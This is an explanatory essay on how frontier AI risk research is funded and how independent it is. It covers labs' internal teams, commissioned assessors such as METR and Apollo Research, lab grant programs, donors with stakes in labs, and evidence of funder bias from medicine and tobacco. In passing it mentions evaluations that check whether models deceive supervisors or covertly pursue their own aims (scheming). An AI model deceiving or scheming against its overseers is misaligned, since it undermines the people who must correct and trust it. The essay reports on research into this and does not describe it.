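# Relevance and Independence in AI Risk Research: Work Funded by Labs and Work by Outsiders

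## What are relevance and independence, and why do they conflict?

AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how well the safeguards against that harm work. For example, researchers test whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its supervisors, and whether its developer could keep it from being stolen. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers call these companies labs.

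AI labs study the risks of their own models, and universities, nonprofits, governments and assessors invited by the labs study them too. Decision relevance and independence both matter to anyone who has to act on this research. Decision relevance is how much research can affect a particular decision, which depends on whether it answers the right question, in time, for someone with the power to act. Independence is freedom from the assessed party's control over funding, staff, scope, access, conclusions and publication.

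Relevance and independence are hard to combine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a company's statements about its own models draw on inside access but lack credibility, while third parties may have no conflict of interest but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. They propose more outside auditing with deeper access, and several of them have a stake in that proposal because they work for organizations that assess labs. But the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association whose members include labs, describes a similar division of strengths, with internal teams knowing their systems deeply and outsiders bringing independent methods and a fresh perspective.

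### Three kinds of research, and the documents they feed

Internal research is risk research by a lab's own employees. A commissioned assessment is done by an outside body at a lab's invitation and on agreed terms, whether or not the lab pays. An embedded assessor is an outside assessor who works inside a lab, with access to internal systems, records or staff. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedding assessors in September 2026. Outside research comes from universities, nonprofits or others without privileged access to the lab they study, meaning access the public lacks, such as to unreleased models, the raw text of a model's reasoning, internal data or staff.

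These categories depend on access and invitation, so they don't show who paid for the research. A university group that probes a public chatbot does outside research even if a grant from the chatbot's maker pays for the work. One organization can also do more than one kind of research. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents, publishes its own measurements of what such agents can do and also works with labs to assess particular models and incidents.

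Much of this research influences decisions through three kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with making a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, the lab adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The lab reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model. In a risk report, the lab assesses how much risk its models pose and gives the evidence and reasoning behind that assessment.

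Commissioned assessors contribute to these documents or check them. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). Outside research reaches these documents less directly. Labs often cite third-party benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, in their system cards.

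### What makes research relevant

Whether research is relevant to a decision depends on the research question, the timing, the researchers' access and the audience. The French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise to start by settling how their work is relevant to decisions, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

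A good study has little effect if it answers the wrong question. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes how the Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the governments in the biodiversity convention, and those governments largely ignored it. Similarly, a careful test of a model's knowledge of pathogens might be of little use to a lab that needs to know whether the model helps with the steps that stop most people from making a weapon.

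Timing matters because a lab has more options before a release, when it can still delay or add a safeguard. After the release, it can patch or withdraw the product, or apply the lesson to the next model. Yet Kalkar and colleagues note reports that labs demand results from assessors on very short timelines. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as a lab changes the model or the software around it.

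A researcher's access determines which questions they can study. To repeat a lab's test, an assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. If a lab uses its most dangerous system only internally, tests of its public products will reveal little about that system.

The audience for a finding is whoever can act on it. A confidential memo may be exactly what a release team needs but useless to a legislator who never sees it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for publication on the grounds that clear reports let policymakers, regulators, companies and consumers compare systems and make their own decisions. So research does not always have to be close to a lab to be relevant. A study of models already on sale may be highly relevant to a law about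 such models, though it comes too late to inform the labs' decisions to release them.

### The parts of independence

An assessor can be partly independent, though people often speak of independence as all or nothing. A lab can hold control at several points, and an assessor may depend on the lab at only some of them.

Funding is the most familiar threat to independence. A fee may depend on the result, or one client may supply so much of an assessor's income that the assessor cannot afford to lose that client. Funding can also give the funder access to information. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark did not know this, and that it was disclosed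 only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. OpenAI's access does not prove that o3's score on the benchmark was wrong.

A lab that chooses its own assessor can pick a lenient one, or drop a strict one next time. It can also limit the scope of an assessment so that even a strict assessor doesn't examine the worst risks. Brundage and colleagues observe that a narrow scope lets a company keep a commitment in form but not in substance. Ties between an assessor's staff and the labs are hard to avoid, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the labs and excluding all of them might leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the lab they audit and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

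Even if an assessment has been independent up to the point of publication, a lab that controls publication can compromise that independence. The lab may have a contractual right to remove non-public information from an assessor's report (a redaction right), or it may be able to block the report altogether. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), studies of early audits found that many "external" assessments were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and might be able to veto the publication of negative results.

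These controls are separate, so refusing a lab's money does not remove all of them. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier lab employees, but it relies on labs for access and large amounts of free model use. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that AVERI, the auditing organization where Miles Brundage works, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts model credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even when payment does not depend on the result, an auditor may believe that future work or continued access does.

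*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body to judge labs' accounts of who controls them. Its test of whether that body's members are independent is who can remove them and who pays them. METR and AVERI do well on pay. They do less well on removal, because no lab can dismiss their staff but any lab can decline to invite them back. This is a source of pressure, but judging whether an assessor has given in to it requires looking at that assessor's record.

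### Why the two pull apart

The most useful general account of the problem comes from environmental research. Cash and colleagues studied water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries, and asked why some research influences decisions and some goes unused. They concluded that research needs three qualities to influence decisions. Salience is how relevant the information is to the choices someone faces. Credibility is whether that person thinks the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether they think the process behind it was unbiased, fair and respectful of the values and concerns of those involved. The audience judges all three, so a report may be credible to a lab's engineers but not to a senator.

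Decision relevance is close to salience, but it also includes whether the audience has power to act. Independence matters to credibility because most readers cannot check technical work themselves. Cash and colleagues argue that readers instead judge the work by who took part and how the process ran, and discount results that seem to come from interests rather than science. Independence also matters to legitimacy. Research on catastrophic risks within a lab-approved scope could be sound and timely and still look unfair to people who are worried about a hiring tool that treats them badly. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar complaint about current plans for independent assessment, which focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

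The qualities conflict because a step that raises one can lower another. When decision makers help to set the questions, researchers are more likely to answer the ones that matter, but the results may look biased. Researchers who keep their distance protect their credibility but lose the contact that told them what to ask. Cash and colleagues find that research tends to fail once its audience judges any of the three qualities to be too low, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that followed, therefore recommends managing the boundary between researchers and decision makers to raise all three together.

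That is sometimes possible. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions they wanted a model of the local aquifer to answer, and federal and university scientists built it, with peer review. A local water district manager and an agricultural adviser mediated, and both were accountable to more than one side. In parts of Texas, water districts were ready to limit pumping by the late 1990s but lacked the evidence to persuade their own constituents because they had no close ties to researchers. A few cases can't establish a general rule, and Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for the balance.

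The problem also looks harder for AI labs than it was in their cases. Nebraska's farmers had a stake in the answer, which could lead to limits on their pumping, but other people did the modeling. A lab is the main user of research on its models, the subject of that research, and the owner of most of the evidence. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends, among other arrangements, placing research scientists inside the agencies that manage natural resources. An assessor embedded at a lab is in a similar position, but the host is a company with a product to sell.

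### What third-party assessments are for

How much independence an assessor needs depends on the job. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes.

- **Confirmation** is a check on the lab's own assessment. The assessor may rerun the lab's tests, examine whether they measure what they are supposed to, or review the reasoning that leads from the results to a conclusion about safety. If a lab reports that a model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, for instance, an assessor might repeat those particular tests.
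- **Robustness** work applies different methods to the same safety claims. METR uses its own tasks to measure how well models do AI research unaided, and Apollo Research, another assessor, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Attempts to break a model's safeguards also belong here.
- **Supplementation** adds expertise or staff that the lab lacks. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the lab's internal team to use.

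Confirmation is likely to be relevant because it bears directly on the lab's pending decision, but the assessor works within a framework the lab designed. A document review is also limited because documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Robustness work lets the assessor choose more of the method, but it takes more time and usually requires more hands-on access. Supplementation can be extremely useful to a lab while giving the public little reason for extra confidence, since its main purpose is not to test the lab's claims. A system card's statement that outside experts took part could refer to any of these.

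Labs and auditors disagree about how much access assessors should have and how independent they must be. The Forum would give them only the minimum information necessary, and it accepts that a lab's own employees can do open-ended robustness work if they are sufficiently independent of the teams behind the original tests. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to have deep access to non-public information under secure conditions, and say that a company's internal auditors are not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

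### An illustration with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between access and freedom to publish. Suppose a new model has a serious problem with probability p = 20%. An assessor detects a fraction d of such problems, raises no false alarms, and withholds from the public a fraction s of those it finds, either because of a contract or out of caution.

A clean public report can then come about in two ways. Either the model has no serious problem, which has probability 1 − p, or it has one that the assessor missed or withheld, which has probability p(1 − d(1 − s)). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a serious problem after a clean public report is

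p(1 − d(1 − s)) / (p(1 − d(1 − s)) + 1 − p).

| Assessor | d | s | Chance of a serious problem after a clean public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with little access | 0.3 | 0 | 14.9% |
| Insider who withholds half | 0.8 | 0.5 | 13.0% |
| Insider who withholds nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 4.8% |

The insider finds far more than the outsider, but withholding half of those findings removes most of the advantage for the public. The two public reports are equally informative when 0.8(1 − s) = 0.3, so the insider's is more informative only when the withheld share s is below 62.5%.

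Unlike the public, the lab may learn everything the insider finds. Suppose 20 of 100 such models have a serious problem. The outsider finds and publishes 6. The insider who withholds half finds 16, tells the lab about all of them and publishes 8. If the lab fixes whatever it hears about, the insider prevents much more harm than the outsider, even though the public learns only slightly more. If the lab acts only under public pressure, only the published findings matter, and an insider who withheld somewhat more would do worse than the outsider.

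In real cases, s may be higher for the problems that matter most, because a lab has most reason to withhold the worst findings. A narrow scope would also lower d, even if everything found were published. Readers also rarely know s. A reader who saw a clean report from the insider who withholds half, and assumed that nothing had been withheld, would put the remaining risk at 4.8% when it was really 13.0%.

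## Who studies the risks of frontier models, and who pays?

Labs run most of the evaluations that appear in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies the evaluator and the evaluator's funders for all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models. It classes 68% of the evaluations as internal.

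The count weights every evaluation equally. A month of specialist testing and a quick run of a standard benchmark would each add one to the total, so the 68% is only a rough guide to whose evidence decided a release.

The same few outside evaluators appear in different labs' cards. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of the small group of specialized private evaluators, and add a few government agencies, such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The evaluators' funding also comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The mapping showed more concentration than chance alone would produce, and some evaluators had funding from labs they help to evaluate. A shared funder doesn't make two assessments wrong, but readers who treat them as separate opinions should know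 that one foundation may have paid for both, and that its withdrawal could weaken both assessors at once.

The mapping can include only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and the gaps may be large. At METR, for instance, staff sort information about funding and model access into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Epoch AI, the research nonprofit that developed FrontierMath, lists only donations of $70,000 or more and may leave out paid work worth less than $30,000 (*Funders*). Undisclosed support could include many small donations, which would make the real network less concentrated than the mapping shows, or help from labs, which would tie evaluators more closely to the companies they study.

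### Fees, donations, access and credits

A lab can support an assessor by paying a fee for a particular assessment, donating to its general work, giving it free access to a model, or providing computing credits to cover the cost of running one. An assessor with enough donors can pay for computing without the credits, but only the lab can provide early access to an unreleased model.

Kalkar and colleagues find that labs control the terms of outside evaluations whether or not they pay for them. Outsiders who are unpaid have little incentive to evaluate models and may still face limits on what they can report, while paying them can create a conflict of interest.

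OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment, credits or both, and some decline it. No payment depends on the results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The document also says that OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An assessor that declined compensation would still need that approval.

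### How four assessors support themselves

**METR** relies on donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks. Labs also give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure model use, and METR uses them for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. METR calls this support significant but doesn't give its dollar value.

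METR's ban on donations from frontier lab employees replaced a looser rule. In 2025 its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Barnes listed this policy and free model access as examples of METR's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*.

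On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money is for work on autonomous capabilities, self-improving AI, monitoring systems, risk assessments and incidents, according to METR's *Updates*. Commitments may be paid over several years, so the figure is not an annual budget. It is still a large sum for an assessor, and METR needs it partly because it competes with labs for staff. Barnes said that the pay at AI companies constrains METR's recruiting, and that recruiting is the main limit on its research.

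METR's policy is to try to remove conflicts of interest and to disclose any remaining ones in its report on the relevant assessment. This disclosure is more useful than a general statement on a website because readers see the conflict next to the finding it might affect. However, it depends on METR's own judgment of what counts as a conflict.

Apollo Research thinks labs should pay for evaluations. It generally asks for a fair market price because it thinks evaluation should grow into an established industry. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from any organization it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab off that lab's evaluation. Accepting fees but not grants makes some sense, because a fee for a defined job ends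 with the job, while an open-ended grant from the same lab could come to support the whole organization.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised a first round of investment, led by the firm 50Y, to build products that monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It planned to start with companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so a lab could become both a customer for Apollo's software and the subject of its assessments. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved the third and sixth board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. The board had three seats at the time, so there was one such director, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Philanthropy still pays for some of Apollo's research and governance work.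 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had earlier recommended a grant of $2,178,700 (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research general support*).

**Transluce**, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, combines donations with sales. Its appeal *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, from around the end of 2025, sought $11 million for the year. At the time, earned revenue supplied about 20% of its funding. Transluce hopes to turn that revenue into a sustainable business and to use donations for public service work that commercial incentives would not support. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use its software to analyze agents' behavior, as do METR and Apollo. The appeal did not break down revenue by customer, so donors could not tell from it how much came from labs.

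**SecureBio**, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, decides case by case whether to ask a company to cover the cost of an assessment or to take no funding for it. It discloses the arrangement in every public report and accepts no funding that depends on the results. Its government work includes joining a consortium to develop tests of biological threats for the European Commission, after an earlier contract with CAISI (SecureBio, 2026).

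SecureBio's largest potential conflict of interest is a $17.2 million grant to its Detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The grant came from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. SecureBio's evaluation team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, according to the organization's *Building a three-day early warning*. The grant can pay only for detection, and it places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research or publish. These protections are substantial, but SecureBio still has an interest in a second grant, and its evaluators know this even if nobody mentions it.

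According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual total and counts money from charities acting on a developer's behalf toward the cap. People could disagree about whether a foundation like OpenAI's acts on the company's behalf.

Assessors have started to write such rules together. Transluce set up the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, and SecureBio helped write the forum's standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal among the subjects it covers.

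### Labs' money for outside researchers

Labs also pay for outside research. Their main joint effort is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in October 2023 with philanthropic partners, including the investor Jaan Tallinn and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. Together they committed over $10 million, mainly to develop new ways to evaluate models and try to break their safeguards.

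The labs had a voice in the fund from the start, but at first an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered it with help from an advisory committee. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the committee would include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in grantmaking. Meridian wrote in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* that it also planned to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies.

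That arrangement ended after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum now manages the fund directly and plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum, which is an association of labs, therefore decides which outsiders get the labs' money.

The first grants, in 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had approached. For the second round, the fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million, or roughly half a million dollars each. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State University and the University of Toronto among the recipients. It mentions a rigorous review but doesn't name the reviewers.

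According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supports research only on models that are already deployed, and it promised to make the results of the first round public. The announcements mention no right for the labs to review findings before publication. But results on a deployed model come too late to affect its release.

Apollo, SecureBio and FAR.AI all received grants in the second round. Apollo has a policy against taking miscellaneous grants from organizations it evaluates, which makes its grant awkward. The grant may comply with the policy as written, since Apollo does not evaluate the Forum and philanthropists supplied part of the fund, but some of the money came from labs whose models Apollo tests.

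Labs run larger grant programs of their own, often on other subjects. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 projects by outside organizations on economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI. According to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI invited the recipients to test, challenge and build on proposals it had published in April. Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) lists recipients from across the American political spectrum, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute. One grant, to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, does concern catastrophic risk. The organization is to build an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

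Anthropic's spending has a similar emphasis. The company committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects and $150 million to fellowships for people starting their careers, according to *Anthropic Invests $350 Million to Explore AI's Economic Impact* (Miller, 2026). Neither program mainly tests Anthropic's own models. The combined $350 million is about 35 times the size of the AI Safety Fund at its launch. Recipients may be completely free to publish and still be working on a question the lab chose.

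This may change as the OpenAI Foundation grows. It was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, and in *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba called for independent institutions to evaluate model safety. If the foundation funds such institutions, a major shareholder in OpenAI will be paying the bodies that evaluate OpenAI's models.

### Donors with stakes in labs

Assessors that turn down lab money depend mostly on philanthropy, where a few donors dominate. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Epoch AI's published list of donations shows about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, roughly 96% of the total for donations with a stated amount.

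Income from a few donors can also be unstable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and covered the gap from its reserves. Nonprofits sometimes record a multi-year grant as revenue in a single year, so the drop doesn't prove that donors lost interest.

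Several of the field's main donors have invested in Anthropic. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Moskovitz and Schmidt had taken part. Coefficient Giving has funded Apollo, SecureBio and Epoch. Schmidt's philanthropic organization, Schmidt Sciences, has funded METR, Epoch and the AI Safety Fund, and Tallinn has given to the last two. These donors held stakes in Anthropic in 2021, but the announcement doesn't show what they hold now.

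Some evaluators are linked to labs through firms and investors. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that invested in Apollo's first funding round, had earlier invested in Anthropic's first two, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Apollo's policy bars investments from the organizations it evaluates, but not from their shareholders. Jane Street was a significant investor in Anthropic's May 2026 round, according to GIC (2026), which co-led the round. METR's Jane Street donors are individuals rather than the firm, so that connection is weaker.

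It isn't obvious which way a donor's stake in a lab would bias the research they fund. A donor who owns part of Anthropic might prefer mild reports on Anthropic, but could also profit from harsh ones on OpenAI. Some investors also say they want to influence a lab's conduct. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* recounts that Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, offered Anthropic a shareholder who cared about its mission. For a stake to affect a finding, the donor would have to let it influence grants, or the assessor would have to guess at the donor's wishes and write accordingly. Either is possible, but a stake alone is not evidence of either.

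Readers could judge more easily if assessors disclosed these links. METR and Epoch name their larger donors, and Apollo named its investors, but none lists those backers' holdings in labs alongside the names. Epoch does disclose that it invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

The table sets out the likely pressures on each type of body and what a reader can learn about its funding.

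| Type of body | Funding source | Possible pressure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team at a lab | The lab's budget | Managers' priorities; the value of any shares that staff hold | The employer is obvious, but individual shareholdings are private |
| Assessor that charges labs, such as Apollo Research | Fees, investors and some grants | Repeat business; sales of products to labs | Fee policy and investors' names |
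| Assessor that charges some labs, such as SecureBio | Payment of costs, foundation grants and government contracts | Repeat business; renewal of a grant from a lab's shareholder | Funding, or its absence, in every public report |
| Assessor that refuses lab money, such as METR | Donations, a government contract and free model use | Loss of access; the wishes of large donors | Main donors' names and remaining conflicts, but no value for free model use |
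| Nonprofit with donations and sales, such as Transluce or Epoch AI | Donations and paid work, some of it for labs | Customers' wishes; reliance on one large donor | Transluce gives the share it earns; Epoch itemizes large donations and names clients |
| University or think tank with a lab grant | One lab or the AI Safety Fund | The funder's choice of subject; hope of another grant | Funders announce recipients, but not always the size of each grant |
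| Government institute | Public budget | Changing political priorities | Public spending records |

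## Does the funder change the findings?

A funder can influence research without altering the data. It can fund some questions and not others, favor a study design likely to give a welcome answer, encourage a generous reading of the results, or keep an unwelcome study from being published. Researchers may make similar choices unasked, because they hope for another grant or have come to share the funder's outlook.

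Some of these effects are easier to detect than others. Readers can catch a generous interpretation by comparing a paper's conclusions with its results, and they can judge a study's design if the paper describes it. But they have no paper to check when nobody funded a question or published a study.

### Evidence from medicine

The best measurements come from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, and that trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the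 papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

The review gives its results as risk ratios. Here, a risk ratio is the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature, divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness results favor the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
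| Overall conclusions favor the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favor the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independently sponsored studies favored a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The evidence on harms is too limited to show a difference in either direction.

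The review does not support the explanation that industry-sponsored trials are more careless. Reviewers usually judge a trial's risk of bias with a standard checklist. They ask whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and concealed the order of assignment, whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out some outcomes. Industry-sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most of these points, and better on blinding.

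The checklist doesn't cover choices that a sponsor makes before and after the trial. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative and then run an impeccable trial. The drug does beat the alternative, but a doctor choosing between good treatments needs a different comparison. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports the authors' list of possible influences, which runs from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. The last row of the table is some evidence of spin, since the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their results less often.

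Part of the pattern may have a more innocent explanation, which is that companies pay for trials mainly when they already have reason to think a product works. That would produce more favorable results without distorting any trial, but it would not explain why conclusions and results disagree. Lundh and colleagues conclude that an industry bias exists and do not treat the difference as a sign of better products. But nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the 1.27 figure does not isolate the effect of funding.

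Even in medicine, comparing sponsored studies with independent ones fails when one company pays for most of the research. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, an analysis of research on a suction treatment for wounds, found that one manufacturer had sponsored about two thirds of the randomized trials, and that the data were insufficient to determine the effect of sponsorship. Research on frontier models is similar, because labs run most of the evaluations in their own system cards.

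### The topics that companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics of corporate and academic AI papers, but not their findings. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used an OpenAI model to help classify the papers, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which left 3,578 academic papers and 1,527 corporate ones.

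Safety research overall made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the companies' safety work concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while research on bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight topics related to the use of AI in the world. About 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate papers matched. The table gives the counts, with rates per 1,000 papers in parentheses.

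| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (14.8) | 9 (5.9) |
| Misinformation | 53 (14.8) | 8 (5.2) |
| Finance | 36 (10.1) | 9 (5.9) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (7.8) | 24 (15.7) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (4.5) | 6 (3.9) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (4.5) | 5 (3.3) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 (4.2) | 7 (4.6) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.8) | 2 (1.3) |

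Universities published at nearly three times the companies' rate on misinformation, and the gap on medicine was almost as large. (The paper's text gives 57 academic papers on medicine rather than 53, which makes little difference.) But companies published at about twice the universities' rate on accuracy, even though errors by their models can lead to lawsuits. This fits a commercial motive, since customers want accurate models, but not the simpler idea that companies avoid every awkward subject. The rates were similar on persuasion and addiction, and both groups published very little on them.

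Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that focuses on unlikely but catastrophic risks from the models themselves. The second cause makes it harder to judge the effect of the first, because people who already worry about such risks may join a lab to work on them. The lab would then have hired researchers who already had these interests, rather than changing what interested them.

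The counts are also limited as evidence about funders. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, so a university paper that a company paid for counts as academic. They left out system cards, which report much of the labs' testing, and could count only what the companies had published. They found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, and noted reports that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons.

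The topics companies choose still have extra influence because other researchers read and cite the resulting papers. The corporate papers had 119,845 citations and the academic papers had 78,858, though the companies had published fewer than half as many papers.

### The comparison with tobacco

A funder's choice of questions has mattered a great deal in at least one industry, tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' support for AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's support for health research.

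In 1954, tobacco companies faced falling demand after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. They ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with the people who safeguard public health, and set up a body to pay independent scientists. By 1986 this body, now called the Council for Tobacco Research, had provided more than $130 million in support for research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was sound, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of tobacco on health. The people choosing the grants, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous and looked for work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The scientists did not have to falsify anything for this to help the industry. The motives behind the program came out only through litigation in the 1990s.

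Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies began funding AI ethics in similar circumstances, as their public image worsened and the threat of legislation grew. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. They could not determine the funding of another 16, so the share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. If past jobs and support during graduate school also count, the figure rises to 32 of the 33.

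Of the 83 professors in the sample who worked on AI and had known funding, 48 had received such money. That is 58%, the same share as among the ethics researchers. So the companies may have been funding AI research in general, with no special interest in its critics.

These numbers measure exposure to company money rather than its effects. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded professors, and they say they cannot prove any intent to influence. They argue that no intent is needed, because researchers who depend on grants will drift toward proposals that the funder likes. The computer scientist Rediet Abebe made a similar point on a conference panel in 2020, according to VentureBeat. Abebe said that one person might manage to keep funding and work separate, but a group with the same funder will shift toward work that serves it. If that is right, showing that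 each researcher is honest doesn't rule out influence by the funder.

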